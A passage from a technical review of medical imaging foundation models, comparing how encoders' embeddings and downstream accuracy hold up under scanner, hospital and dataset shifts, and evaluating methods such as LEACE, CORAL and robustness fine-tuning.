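Muthyala and colleagues attribute the loss to the way these encoders summarise an image. The encoders divide the image into small patches, compute a vector for each and combine the vectors into one embedding. RAD-DINO, for instance, divides an image 518 pixels wide into 1,369 patches. If the embedding were a plain average and a lesion changed one patch's vector by *δ*, the embedding would change by only *δ*/1,369. When the researchers averaged only the patches at the altered location, the probes detected nearly every change, with an AUC of at least 0.99 wherever the whole-image probe had been close to guessing.

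Some of these figures are hard to believe. A frozen encoder working from a smaller version of the image detected the 4-pixel blur almost perfectly, while a network trained specifically on the pixels around the known location had an AUC of only 0.685. In a control where the researchers altered images at each encoder's own input size, neither the whole-image embedding nor the local patches revealed a 4-pixel change. For changes 16 and 32 pixels wide, the AUC was 0.69 to 0.99 with local patches and 0.51 to 0.90 with the whole-image embedding. The control supports the view that summarising loses information, but less than the main results suggest.

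Real lesions show a similar pattern. Muthyala and colleagues trained probes on 3,001 X-rays to detect calcifications, nodules and masses, and divided the positive test images by lesion size. RAD-DINO's AUC was 0.85 for the larger nodules and 0.61 for the smaller ones. A single AUC for all nodules would be about 0.73, which would hide this difference. AUC was lower for small lesions in 14 of the 15 combinations of encoder and lesion type. But small lesions are harder for any method to detect, so this gap alone doesn't prove that the summary discarded them.

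When the researchers averaged only the patches inside the lesion's marked outline, the AUC was at least 0.90 for every encoder and lesion type. This overstates what a working tool could achieve, because the tool would first have to find the lesion. A probe could also succeed partly by recognising lung tissue, because the comparison regions were taken at random from other patients' images and matched the lesions in area but not necessarily in position. Lesions lie mostly in the lungs, while a random region may show a shoulder or the edge of the image.

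The study shows which tasks would be poor tests of robustness to a scanner change, although it doesn't test such a change itself. Blur, noise and thicker slices destroy small details first, so an encoder could pass a robustness test that uses only large, obvious findings and still fail on early lung cancer.

### The case for accuracy

Embedding measures still cannot replace accuracy, because a tool affects patients through its predictions. Large embedding drift can leave every prediction unchanged, so a hospital that rejected an encoder because of drift alone might lose a useful tool.

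*Validation of Diagnostic Artificial Intelligence Models for Prostate Pathology* (2025) scanned the same prostate slides on Hamamatsu, Leica and Grundium devices and compared the cancer grades that models assigned. It measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and penalises a two-grade difference four times as heavily as a one-grade difference. Average agreement between scanners was 0.91 with the UNI encoder and 0.93 with Virchow2. Most slides received the same grade on every scanner, and most differences were a single grade.

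Both encoders had been among the less stable when Thiringer and colleagues compared embeddings of breast cancer slides across scanners. The two studies used different tissue and scanners, but the prostate results show that embeddings can drift a lot without large changes in diagnosis. A model could still repeat the same mistake on every scanner, so consistent grades aren't necessarily correct. A one-grade difference can also matter, particularly between the lowest two grades, where it may decide whether a patient is treated or only monitored.

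Measures of how strongly an embedding encodes the scanner can be equally poor guides to accuracy. With 11 of the blood-cell encoders, Sharma and Tapadiva could identify the source of an image with 99.7% accuracy on average, even after they equalised the mix of cell types. Source-identification accuracy barely correlated with how much macro-F1 fell on new collections (−0.09), but all 11 encoders scored between 99% and 100%, so there was very little variation to correlate.

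Judging encoders on stability alone would also favour those that discard image content. Assefa and colleagues found encoders whose embeddings hardly changed with slice spacing, but predictions made from those embeddings were little better than guessing. The problem is less obvious in the chest X-ray encoders, which are useful for large findings but would still look stable if a machine erased the small ones. Measuring accuracy on a suitable task reveals both problems.

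The case for relying on downstream accuracy is strongest when the tool, task and threshold are already fixed. A hospital that wants to use one tool on a new scanner can test it on local patients with known diagnoses, and a good result matters more than any amount of drift in the embeddings. The case is much weaker for an encoder that many developers will reuse, because nobody can measure accuracy on tasks that don't exist yet. Measuring the embeddings can reveal a change that doesn't show up in accuracy on any current task.

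### Which question each score answers

Kömen and colleagues evaluate encoders at two levels, the embeddings and the outputs of models built on them. The scores measure different things, even within the same level.

| Score | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Accuracy on new images from the training source | Does the embedding contain enough information for this task under familiar conditions? |
| Accuracy on another source, with nothing retrained | Does this tool still work there, whatever has changed? |
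| Pooled AUC | How well does the tool rank patients from all hospitals together, including any help from differences in prevalence? |
| AUC for each hospital | How well does it separate diseased from healthy patients within one hospital? |
| Worst-group accuracy | Which patients does the average leave out? |
| Calibration error, or sensitivity at a fixed threshold | Can the hospital keep using the same probabilities and cut-offs? |
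| Accuracy after fine-tuning | How robust is this combination of pretrained model and training method? |
| Detection of small, controlled changes | Does the embedding retain detail of this size? |
| Cosine drift or CKA on matched pairs | Does a change in acquisition alone alter the embeddings, or the relations among them? |
| Robustness index | Do an image's neighbours share its disease or its hospital? |

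## Removing the acquisition signal and testing again

A probe may fail at a new hospital when the embeddings clearly identify the hospital, but that hospital signal may not have caused the failure. Researchers can test this by removing the signal from the embeddings and measuring accuracy again. If the signal was the cause, accuracy should recover. If accuracy stays low, the cause may lie elsewhere, or the removal may have destroyed information the probe needed. As a control, researchers can remove the same number of random directions from the embeddings to see how much accuracy is lost just from having fewer directions.

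### A probe tested on the seventeenth dataset

In *Dataset-Specific Encoding of Image Content Underlies Cross-Dataset Failure*, Luu and Tuchinov (2026) used 4,167 brain MRI scans from 17 public datasets covering tumours, multiple sclerosis, stroke, epilepsy, neurodegenerative disease and healthy volunteers. They turned each scan into eight frozen representations. Six came from pretrained encoders, one from an untrained network and one from 26 simple image statistics.

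They then trained linear probes to predict the MRI sequence (T1, T1 with a contrast agent, T2 or FLAIR). The sequence was the only suitable content label that all 17 datasets shared, and it is easy to recognise, which makes failures easier to interpret. It is still an odd choice of content, because it is a scanner setting and not a trait of the patient.

The researchers first trained each probe on a single dataset and tested it on other patients from the same dataset. They then trained a probe on 16 datasets and tested it on the seventeenth, repeating this until every dataset had been the test set. The table shows balanced accuracy, averaged over the ten datasets with more than one sequence. Guessing among the four sequences would score 0.25. The first column of scores shows how well a probe could identify a scan's dataset, where guessing would score 0.06.

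| Representation | Naming the dataset | Sequence, same dataset | Sequence, new dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3DINO | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.72 |
| SAM-Med3D | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| BrainFM | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.55 |
| BrainIAC | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.50 |
| Untrained network | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.49 |
| SwinUNETR | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.47 |
| MedicalNet | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.44 |
| Image statistics | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.44 |

Every representation contains enough information to recognise the sequence within a dataset, so missing information cannot explain the failures on new datasets. Even 3DINO and SAM-Med3D lose about a quarter of a point. 3DINO, BrainFM and BrainIAC rank in the same order as they did under simulated artifacts.

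BrainFM and BrainIAC were trained mainly on brain MRI, yet neither was significantly better than the untrained network. Both are designed for scans with the skull removed, but five of the ten test datasets keep it. On the other five, BrainFM scored 0.64 and BrainIAC 0.55, well below 3DINO (0.81) and SAM-Med3D (0.75). Architecture doesn't explain 3DINO's lead either, because the same network with random weights scored only 0.50. 3DINO and SAM-Med3D were both trained on CT and MRI scans of many organs. Luu and Tuchinov think this breadth helped, but that is still a hypothesis because each group has only two encoders.

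### Three possible causes

Luu and Tuchinov consider three explanations for the failures. The embedding may encode which dataset an image came from so strongly that the probe relies on that information. All of a dataset's embeddings may be shifted by the same vector. Or the direction that separates one sequence from another may differ between datasets.

The first explanation fits the results poorly. 3DINO was the best at identifying datasets and also the best at recognising sequences in new datasets. The same network with random weights was the worst at identifying datasets (0.79) and still transferred badly.

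To test the second explanation, the researchers used centring, which subtracts each dataset's average embedding before training and testing the probe. If a shared shift is the only problem, centring removes it and accuracy recovers. But the average also depends on the mix of sequences, since a dataset with many T1 scans has an average closer to the T1 embeddings. So the researchers ran a second version that subtracts the midpoint of the sequences' averages. This version needs the new dataset's labels, so it can diagnose a failure but cannot help a hospital that has no labels.

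Neither version changed accuracy significantly for any representation. The largest gain was 0.06, for 3DINO. With only ten test datasets, a real gain of that size could fail a significance test, but it is far too small to explain most of the loss.

The third explanation is easiest to see with an embedding of two numbers, *x* and *y*.

| | T1 scans | T2 scans |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset A | (−1, 0) | (1, 0) |
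| Dataset B | (5, −1) | (5, 1) |

In dataset A, the sequences differ along *x*, and a probe trained there predicts T2 when *x* is above zero. Every scan in dataset B has *x* above zero, so the probe labels them all T2. If B has equal numbers of both sequences, centring moves its scans to (0, −1) and (0, 1). Now *x* is zero for all of them, so the probe cannot separate the sequences. They are just as far apart in B as in A, but they differ along *y*, which the probe does not use.

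If B's scans had been at (4, 0) and (6, 0), centring would have moved them to (−1, 0) and (1, 0) and restored perfect accuracy.

A probe trained on both datasets could still succeed by predicting T2 when *x* + 10*y* is above zero, so good accuracy on pooled data is weak evidence about a new dataset. When the training data included all 17 datasets, probes on 3DINO and BrainFM recognised the sequence with accuracies of 0.95 and 0.89.

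### Direction consistency

Luu and Tuchinov measure this disagreement with a score called direction consistency. For each dataset *d* and sequence *m*, they calculate an offset:

*o*(*d*, *m*) = average embedding of sequence *m* in dataset *d* − midpoint of the sequence averages in *d*

They then compare the new dataset *h* with the training datasets:

consistency = average over *m* of cos(*o*(*h*, *m*), average of *o*(*d*, *m*) over the training datasets)

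Subtracting the midpoint removes any shared shift. The score is 1 when all the offsets point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles to each other, as in datasets A and B.

Transfer was better where consistency was higher, with a rank correlation of 0.60 across 110 combinations of representation and test dataset. The correlation averaged 0.57 within a single representation, so consistency also helps explain which datasets a given encoder fails on.

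Part of this correlation is almost guaranteed, because the score uses the new dataset's labels and a linear probe needs directions that agree. Two versions of the score avoid this problem. One compares the training datasets only with each other. Its ranking of the 11 representations, including three control versions, had a correlation of 0.69 with their transfer to new datasets.

The other version groups the new dataset's unlabelled scans into clusters and matches the clusters to the known sequences. Its correlation with transfer averaged 0.37 within a representation, compared with 0.03 for the probe's own confidence. For 3DINO and SAM-Med3D, whose clusters were clearer, the correlations were 0.79 and 0.92. A hospital could use this version as a warning before labelling any scans if it knows how many sequences to look for.

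Consistency is not enough for good transfer. BrainIAC scored 0.46, about the same as 3DINO (0.45) and SAM-Med3D (0.48), but transferred much worse. Luu and Tuchinov explain that its offsets point in similar directions but are small compared with the variation among scans of the same sequence. For example, if two sequences average −0.5 and 0.5 along the same direction in every dataset, with a standard deviation of 1, consistency is 1 but a probe using that direction is right only 69% of the time. This may not be the whole explanation, since BrainIAC still scored 0.84 within datasets. A probe's weights also depend on how scans vary around their averages, which the consistency score does not measure.

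Changing the method for scaling image brightness moved consistency and transfer in the same direction. By default, MedicalNet scales brightness using the mean and spread of the non-zero voxels, while 3DINO sets the range from brightness percentiles. Switching MedicalNet to 3DINO's method raised its consistency from 0.21 to 0.37 and its transfer from 0.44 to 0.60. Switching 3DINO to MedicalNet's method lowered its consistency from 0.45 to 0.34 and its transfer from 0.72 to 0.62. This is stronger evidence of a link than a correlation between encoders because the weights stayed the same, although the scaling may also have changed other properties of the embedding.

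### Four ways to remove the dataset signal

Luu and Tuchinov next tried to remove the dataset signal from the embeddings. They fitted each removal method on the 16 training datasets, then trained and tested the sequence probe as before.

Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) trains a linear classifier to identify the dataset, deletes the directions that the classifier uses and repeats the process. The researchers cancelled any step that lowered sequence accuracy by more than five percentage points.

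Least-squares concept erasure (LEACE) gives every dataset the same average embedding while changing the embeddings as little as possible. For an embedding *z* with overall mean *μ* and covariance matrix *Σ*, it computes

*z′* = *z* − *Σ*^(1/2) *P* *Σ*^(−1/2) (*z* − *μ*)

The factor *Σ*^(−1/2) rescales the embedding so that every direction has equal variance. *P* then selects the directions in which the datasets' averages differ, and *Σ*^(1/2) undoes the rescaling. Afterwards, no linear classifier fitted to the same data can identify the dataset better than a constant guess.

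Correlation alignment (CORAL) shifts and stretches each dataset's embeddings so that their mean and covariance match those of the training data. It does this for the new dataset too, without using its labels.

Adversarial removal trains a small network to change the embeddings so that a second network can no longer identify the dataset. The first network also learns to keep the sequence recognisable.

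The table shows sequence accuracy on new datasets for five of the eight representations.

| Representation | Before | INLP | LEACE | CORAL | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3DINO | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.51 |
| SAM-Med3D | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.54 |
| BrainFM | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| BrainIAC | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| MedicalNet | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.40 |

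None of the 32 combinations of removal method and representation improved transfer significantly, and seven made it significantly worse. The change in brightness scaling helped MedicalNet far more than removing the acquisition signal helped any representation.

LEACE and CORAL are the most informative tests because they removed most of the signal. For the seven neural networks, accuracy at identifying the training dataset was 0.84 to 0.95 before removal, 0.03 to 0.26 after LEACE, and at most 0.11 after CORAL. INLP and the adversarial method usually left it above 0.7, so their failure to help is weaker evidence about whether the dataset signal was the cause.

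LEACE also removed information about the sequence. Within the training datasets, sequence accuracy fell by 0.14 to 0.24 for the seven networks, whereas removing the same number of random directions lowered it by at most 0.05. The earlier example shows how this can happen. The averages of datasets A and B differ only along *x*, so LEACE gives every scan the same value of *x*, which deletes the only number that separated the sequences in dataset A. In the version where the sequences separate along *x* in both datasets, LEACE would remove all information about the sequence, although centring would have fixed the probe.

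CORAL fails for another reason. It can match the overall spread of two datasets, but without labels it cannot identify which direction in one corresponds to T1 or T2 in the other.

3DINO with INLP is the clearest case. INLP lowered accuracy at identifying the dataset from 0.95 to 0.67, but accuracy at recognising the sequence fell only from 0.95 to 0.90. Transfer stayed at 0.72, which suggests that the part of the dataset signal that INLP removed was not causing the failure.

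### When the hospital and the disease go together

The loss of sequence information after LEACE may have a further cause. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that methods like LEACE face a conflict between removing one label and keeping another whenever the two are associated. The paper studies privacy, but its argument applies equally to hospital labels.

Suppose 80% of the patients at hospital A and 20% of those at hospital B have a disease. Ideally, the average embedding would depend only on the disease, with *m₁* for diseased patients and *m₀* for healthy ones at either hospital. The hospitals' overall averages would then be 0.8*m₁* + 0.2*m₀* and 0.2*m₁* + 0.8*m₀*, which differ by 0.6(*m₁* − *m₀*). LEACE makes the overall averages equal, which requires *m₁* = *m₀*, so the averages no longer distinguish diseased from healthy patients. If some of that distinction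 survives, embeddings must still differ by hospital among patients with the same diagnosis.

He and colleagues propose a version that makes the averages equal within each diagnosis. This version would change nothing in the example, because diseased patients already have the same average at both hospitals. They tested it on chest X-rays, trying to hide whether a patient had a chest tube while keeping signs of a collapsed lung, which tubes often treat. The new version recovered most of the accuracy that LEACE had lost, and it left about as much information about the tube within each diagnosis as LEACE did. Fitting it requires both labels for each training image.

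Luu and Tuchinov's datasets have the same kind of association. Seven of the 17 contain a single sequence, which is T1 in six of them. LEACE would therefore remove some of the difference between T1 and the other sequences even if the directions agreed perfectly across datasets. Luu and Tuchinov attribute the loss to disagreeing directions, but their experiment doesn't separate the two causes. Repeating LEACE on the ten datasets with several sequences, using the same mix of sequences from each, would help separate them. The mix cannot explain the original failure to transfer, because centring on the sequences' midpoint didn't help.

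### Predicting sex

Correcting a shift helped one representation predict the patient's sex, which ten of the datasets record. The best representation, SAM-Med3D, scored only 0.69 on new datasets, where guessing would score 0.5.

| Representation | Before | Centring | LEACE | CORAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image statistics | 0.51 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.65 |
| MedicalNet | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| BrainFM | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
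| 3DINO | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| SAM-Med3D | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.68 |

Only the image statistics improved significantly, by 0.10 with centring and 0.14 with CORAL. Aligning them to the wrong dataset left their score at 0.52. Part of the failure must therefore have come from a shift between datasets. This is plausible because the statistics include the raw brightness scale, which differs between datasets for reasons unrelated to sex. LEACE did not help, probably because it deletes whole directions, whereas centring only moves each dataset along them.

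The exception is limited because the image statistics do not come from a foundation model. Some encoders improved slightly, but the gains could be due to chance. Direction consistency again correlated with transfer, though less strongly than for the sequence (0.42).

### The cost to segmentation

Removing the site signal can also damage tasks that nobody tested when choosing the removal method. Rahbar removed site directions from the brain MRI encoders in the same study that compared them with an untrained copy. At the last layer, INLP lowered the site score from 0.94 to 0.07, close to the score from guessing. ComBat, which adjusts each site's mean and spread while preserving chosen labels, lowered it to zero.

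Predictions at new sites did not improve significantly. Balanced accuracy for sex was 0.58 without removal, 0.63 after INLP and 0.62 after ComBat. Rahbar suggests that the averaged embedding contained too little clinical information for removal to help. That may be true of sex and autism diagnosis in those scans, but it cannot explain why removal also failed for the MRI sequence, which every representation encoded strongly.

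Rahbar trained a segmentation decoder on data from two sites to outline 13 brain regions, using features from all five stages of the encoder. The decoder had an average Dice score of 0.84 on four other sites, so it worked well at new sites with the site signal still present.

| Directions removed | Average Dice at new sites |
|---|---|
| None | 0.84 |
| Site directions, last stage only | 0.84 |
| Site directions, all five stages | 0.18 |
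| Random directions, all five stages | 0.83 |

The damage was greatest in small, deep structures. Dice fell from 0.83 to 0.004 for the hippocampus and from 0.89 to 0.03 for the putamen, but only from 0.89 to 0.79 for cerebral white matter. Rahbar concludes that the directions that encode the site also encode anatomy.

The experiment may overstate how much anatomical information was lost. Rahbar trained the decoder on the original features and removed the site directions afterwards, so the decoder received input unlike its training data. The random control only partly addresses this, because the features probably vary more between scans along directions that identify the site than along random ones, so removing the site directions would change the input more. Training a new decoder on the altered features would show how much anatomical information they still contain. Whatever that test showed,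 the existing result is clear evidence that a hospital could make its trained decoder less accurate by removing site directions without retraining it.

### Corrections learned from matched images

Matched pairs show what the same tissue looks like under another scanner. Centring and CORAL lack this information because a dataset label only identifies where an image came from. The University of Chicago's *Embedding-Space Harmonization for Robust Foundation Model Deployment* describes FEATMAP, which uses matched pairs to learn a transformation from one condition's embeddings to another's. FEATMAP then applies the transformation to new embeddings without retraining the encoder.

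In the example of datasets A and B, suppose both scanners had imaged the same subjects. Pairing each subject's two points would show that (5, −1) corresponds to (−1, 0) and (5, 1) to (1, 0). A transformation that copied *y* into the first position and set the second to zero would make the old probe work again.

The university reports that FEATMAP made embeddings from different pathology scanners and MRI field strengths more similar and improved performance on later tasks. The university's description gives no figures, so the size of the benefit is unclear. The method needs matched pairs, which the 17 public brain datasets lack because they contain different people.

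Biological labels can also help reduce the acquisition signal. In *fmMAP*, Nguyen and Ho (2026) used tissue labels to train a version of UMAP that brings embeddings of the same tissue together. The method raised the robustness index of all eight pathology encoders they tested, made the hospital harder to predict and classified tissue with more than 96% balanced accuracy. But it is trained to make images with the same label neighbours, which the index also rewards. Testing it on labels not used in training would show whether it preserves other biological information.

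A third option is to change the encoder itself. In July 2026, *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* reported results for ten fine-tuned pathology encoders and released two of them, Phaet (from Phikon-v2) and Mascaret (from Midnight-12k).

Fine-tuning reorganised Phikon-v2's embeddings. The paper clustered the model's Camelyon embeddings without using labels, then used the adjusted Rand index to measure how well the clusters matched the hospitals and the diagnoses. An index of 0 means the match is no better than chance, and 1 means it is perfect.

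| Encoder | Match with hospital | Match with cancer or normal tissue |
|---|---|---|
| Phikon-v2 | 0.46 | 0.00 |
| Phaet | 0.01 | 0.67 |

None of the five hospitals contributed images to the fine-tuning, so the change carried over to new ones.

The paper argues that correcting only the final embedding cannot fully remove the scanner's influence. Its evidence is that the fine-tuned H-Optimus-0 matched tissue across scanners about eight layers earlier than the original. Average precision in the final layer also rose from 0.91 to 0.99. These results show that fine-tuning changed the inner layers, but they don't show that correcting the final embedding would have failed. Applying a method such as FEATMAP to the same images would test that directly.

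### Whether performance rises with the robustness index

If the hospital signal harms predictions, making an encoder more robust should also improve its accuracy. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* tested all ten encoders before and after fine-tuning on several benchmarks, including HEST and Patho-Bench. HEST measures the correlation between predicted and actual gene activity. The Patho-Bench score is the average result, in percent, across 63 tasks such as predicting mutations, tumour grade and survival.

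| Encoder | Robustness index | HEST | Patho-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phikon-v2 (Phaet) | 0.47 → 0.81 | 0.375 → 0.394 | 54.1 → 55.8 |
| Prov-GigaPath | 0.62 → 0.89 | 0.388 → 0.410 | 54.5 → 56.7 |
| Midnight-12k (Mascaret) | 0.76 → 0.92 | 0.395 → 0.417 | 54.6 → 58.0 |
| Phikon | 0.48 → 0.63 | 0.366 → 0.383 | 53.3 → 55.0 |
| UNI2-h | 0.76 → 0.91 | 0.414 → 0.429 | 55.6 → 57.3 |
| H-Optimus-0 | 0.81 → 0.92 | 0.415 → 0.429 | 54.4 → 56.8 |
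| AquaViT | 0.79 → 0.88 | 0.405 → 0.406 | 56.2 → 57.1 |
| Virchow2 | 0.86 → 0.92 | 0.403 → 0.414 | 55.4 → 56.8 |
| H0-mini | 0.81 → 0.87 | 0.396 → 0.408 | 56.7 → 56.9 |
| GenBio-PathFM | 0.89 → 0.92 | 0.420 → 0.418 | 54.0 → 55.8 |

The robustness index rose for every encoder, from 0.72 to 0.87 on average. Patho-Bench scores also rose for all ten and HEST scores for nine, so improving robustness did not harm performance on these tasks. The gains in accuracy were modest, with the average Patho-Bench score rising by 1.7 points. The 43% increase in overall performance given in the paper's abstract refers to a score built from the encoders' ranks.

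Encoders whose index rose more also tended to gain more on HEST, with a rank correlation of about 0.9. For Patho-Bench, the correlation was about 0.4. This fits the idea that the hospital signal had been harming predictions, but it is not strong evidence, because the four encoders with the lowest initial HEST scores gained the most on HEST and may have had more room to improve.

A third benchmark, THUNDER, adds up an encoder's ranks on six tasks, so a lower total is better. The average total fell from about 63 to 50, but about 60% of that improvement came from one task, which measures resistance to adversarial attacks (tiny image changes designed to fool a classifier). Without that task, six encoders improved, UNI2-h stayed the same, and AquaViT, H0-mini and Phikon got worse.

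The cause of the gains is also unclear, because the paper does not describe its fine-tuning method or training images. Extra training on tissue images might have improved the encoders even without making them less sensitive to scanners. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* fully describes an alternative called SPECTRA, which trains LoRA corrections on matched tiles from PLISM.

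SPECTRA trains the encoder to represent each tile as more similar to the tile at the same location under another scanner or stain, and less similar to 899 tiles from other locations. These 900 tiles all come from the same scanner and stain, so the encoder has to find the match from the tissue and cannot do it by recognising the scanner.

With two scanners and three stains kept out of training, SPECTRA improved matching for all seven encoders tested. The share of tiles matched correctly across scanners rose from 75–98% to over 99%. Across stains, it rose from 56–83% to 88–93%. The same tissue locations appeared in training, so this tests new scanners and stains but not new tissue.

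The robustness index rose by between 0.05 and 0.37, depending on the encoder. These gains are somewhat inflated, because the researchers used the index to decide when to stop training. They did not use HEST or a set of 38 slide classification tasks for that decision, and average scores on both rose for every encoder, by 0.002 to 0.017 on HEST and by 0.009 to 0.038 in area under the ROC curve on the slide tasks. These benchmarks are therefore better evidence than the index that the change was useful.

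Average calibration error increased for four of the seven encoders after the acquisition signal was removed. On TCGA-uniform, a tissue classification task built from TCGA slides, scores fell in 20 of 21 combinations of encoder and test, by an average of five percentage points. The encoders may have lost either a hospital shortcut that had raised their earlier scores or useful biological detail. Comparing the encoders on slides where every hospital supplies the same mix of cancers would help distinguish these explanations.

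PLISM itself could cause some loss of detail. Its different stains are on neighbouring sections, so training the encoder to give those sections the same embedding may teach it to ignore small but real differences in the tissue.

Most of these benchmarks measure how well an encoder performs a task, not whether a finished tool keeps working after a hospital replaces its scanner. Kömen and colleagues give more direct evidence that the robustness index matters, since those of their 20 encoders with a lower index tended to generalise less well to other hospitals. Normalising the stain colours or correcting the embeddings for hospital differences reduced the errors but did not eliminate them.

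## Natural-image pretraining compared with medical pretraining

Fine-tuning can make an encoder more robust, but developers also have to choose its pretraining images. Encoders pretrained on photographs, such as DINOv2 and its successor DINOv3, often do well on medical images from new hospitals, even though photographs contain no stains, CT noise or MRI artifacts that an encoder could learn to ignore.

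Most of this evidence concerns accuracy. Little published work compares the embedding stability of DINOv2 or DINOv3 with that of medical encoders. *Does DINOv3 Set a New Medical Vision Standard?* (2025), for example, tests three sizes of DINOv3 on classification, segmentation and registration, but does not measure how the embeddings change with a new scanner.

### Fifteen encoders on mammograms from twelve countries

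In *Benchmarking the Robustness of Foundation Models for Mammography under Domain Shift*, Nguyen, Mehta and colleagues (2026) compared 15 frozen encoders on 15 public datasets. For each of three tasks, they trained a linear probe on one source dataset and applied it unchanged to every other dataset with suitable labels.

- **BI-RADS**, a radiologist's score from 1 to 5 for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The source was VinDr-Mammo, from Vietnam.
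- **Breast density**, in four categories. The source was EMBED, from the United States.
- **Cancer status**. The source was the Australian part of the RSNA dataset.

The other 12 datasets served only for testing, and a source dataset for one task could be a test set for another. The table shows the average AUC on the external datasets. The 95% margins of error are about 0.02 for BI-RADS and cancer and 0.007 for density.

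| Encoder | Pretraining | BI-RADS | Density | Cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | photographs | 0.614 | 0.840 | 0.618 |
| DINOv3 | photographs | 0.635 | 0.848 | 0.677 |
| RAD-DINO | radiology | 0.588 | 0.845 | 0.565 |
| RayDINO | radiology | 0.609 | 0.842 | 0.597 |
| DINOv2-EMBED | DINOv2, then mammograms | 0.612 | 0.821 | 0.620 |
| DINOv3-EMBED | DINOv3, then mammograms | 0.601 | 0.853 | 0.626 |
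| MAE-EMBED | masked autoencoder, then mammograms | 0.523 | 0.776 | 0.526 |
| VersaMammo | mammograms | 0.559 | 0.853 | 0.581 |
| BioMedCLIP | medical images with text | 0.609 | 0.833 | 0.625 |
| UniMedCLIP | medical images with text | 0.612 | 0.845 | 0.594 |
| MedSigLIP | medical images with text | 0.604 | 0.853 | 0.659 |
| Mammo-CLIP | mammograms with text | 0.628 | 0.852 | 0.638 |
| GLAM | mammograms with text | 0.581 | 0.857 | 0.610 |
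| MaMA | mammograms with text | 0.646 | 0.865 | 0.718 |
| Mammo-FM | mammograms with text | 0.688 | 0.846 | 0.714 |

Mammo-FM and MaMA were the strongest encoders on average. DINOv3 came third on BI-RADS and cancer, ahead of every medical encoder trained without text. It came seventh on density, but 14 of the 15 encoders scored between 0.82 and 0.87 on that task.

On average, the mammography encoders trained without text did worse than the two photographic encoders on all three tasks, partly because of MAE-EMBED. Without it, the mammography group would average 0.842 on density, about the same as the photographic encoders (0.844), but would still score lower on BI-RADS (0.591 compared with 0.625) and cancer (0.609 compared with 0.648).

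The closest comparison is of the original DINOv2 and DINOv3 with the versions that Nguyen and colleagues trained further on EMBED. Further training lowered four of the six scores and raised the other two by at most 0.005. DINOv3's score fell by 0.034 on BI-RADS and by 0.051 on cancer. The extra training may have fitted the encoder too closely to one collection, or its settings may have been poor. Training DINOv3 on more photographs for the same number of steps would have helped distinguish these explanations.

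Training on text may explain much of MaMA and Mammo-FM's lead. MaMA's training text was written from tables that included breast density and BI-RADS, so the encoder had already learned from the categories the probes later predicted. This may be why it was best on density. Mammo-FM, which was trained on real clinical reports, did no better than DINOv3 on density.

Mammo-FM's lead over MaMA on BI-RADS came mainly from two datasets with unusual acquisition, one of contrast-enhanced mammograms and one of scanned film. Nguyen and colleagues interpret this as a sign that Mammo-FM is more robust to changes in acquisition. That is plausible, but these datasets also contain different patients. Labels also differ between datasets. On average, AUC fell by 0.092 from the source to the external datasets for both BI-RADS and density, but rose by 0.017 for cancer. The cancer task in VinDr-Mammo used only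 exams scored 1 or 2 (healthy) or 5 (cancer), which excluded the difficult cases in between.

The study plotted embeddings of EMBED and VinDr-Mammo images together for five encoders, including DINOv3, MaMA and Mammo-FM. The two datasets could be told apart in all five maps, so the best encoders still encoded the acquisition signal. The study did not measure drift or any other embedding score.

### A photographic control in pathology

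Pathology has better evidence on the embeddings themselves. Grisi and colleagues tested 20 pathology encoders and included DINOv2-B, the base-size DINOv2, as a control. One of the 20, Hibou-B, has the same training method, number of parameters (86 million) and embedding length as DINOv2-B, but its developers trained it on 512 million tiles from more than a million slides. The table compares the two models. A positive CRoMa margin means that tissue affects the embeddings more than the hospital does.

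| Dataset | Encoder | Accuracy, tissue | Accuracy, hospital | Median CRoMa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon | DINOv2-B | 0.919 | 0.912 | 0.05 |
| Camelyon | Hibou-B | 0.973 | 0.999 | −0.09 |
| TCGA, four cancers | DINOv2-B | 0.607 | 0.573 | 0.01 |
| TCGA, four cancers | Hibou-B | 0.768 | 0.719 | 0.04 |
| Tolkach-ESCA | DINOv2-B | 0.905 | 0.492 | 0.18 |
| Tolkach-ESCA | Hibou-B | 0.967 | 0.901 | 0.13 |

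Hibou-B recognised both the tissue and the hospital better than DINOv2-B on every dataset. On Camelyon and Tolkach-ESCA, DINOv2-B, which was pretrained on photographs, had the better margin between tissue and hospital recognition because it encoded much less about the hospital. It lost that advantage on TCGA, where the tissue is harder to classify, because it encoded less about the biology. The two encoders are not exactly matched, since DINOv2's developers distilled the base model from a much larger one.

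Ranked by median margin among all 21 encoders, DINOv2-B tied for ninth on Camelyon, came 14th on Tolkach-ESCA and was second to last on TCGA. It was the least accurate encoder at recognising tissue on all three datasets. However, pathology training doesn't have to make an encoder sensitive to hospitals. CONCH, which is also the size of DINOv2-B but learned from images with captions, had margins of 0.20, 0.15 and 0.44 on the three datasets.

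### One architecture trained on two kinds of image

In *Domain-generalizable oral cancer classification*, Hua and Zhou (2026) compared two frozen vision transformers of nearly identical size, one trained on pathology tiles (Phikon) and one on ImageNet-21k, a large set of photographs. They trained linear probes to recognise oral cancer and tested them on a kind of image left out of training. In one test, they recoloured images from a single collection to look like images from five laboratories. In the other, they trained at 100× magnification and tested at 400×, or the reverse.

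| Frozen encoder | AUC, new stain colours | AUC, new magnification |
|---|---|---|
| Phikon, pathology | 0.879 ± 0.044 | 0.573 ± 0.160 |
| Vision transformer, photographs | 0.854 ± 0.024 | 0.672 ± 0.047 |
| ResNet-18, photographs | 0.801 ± 0.052 | 0.588 ± 0.028 |

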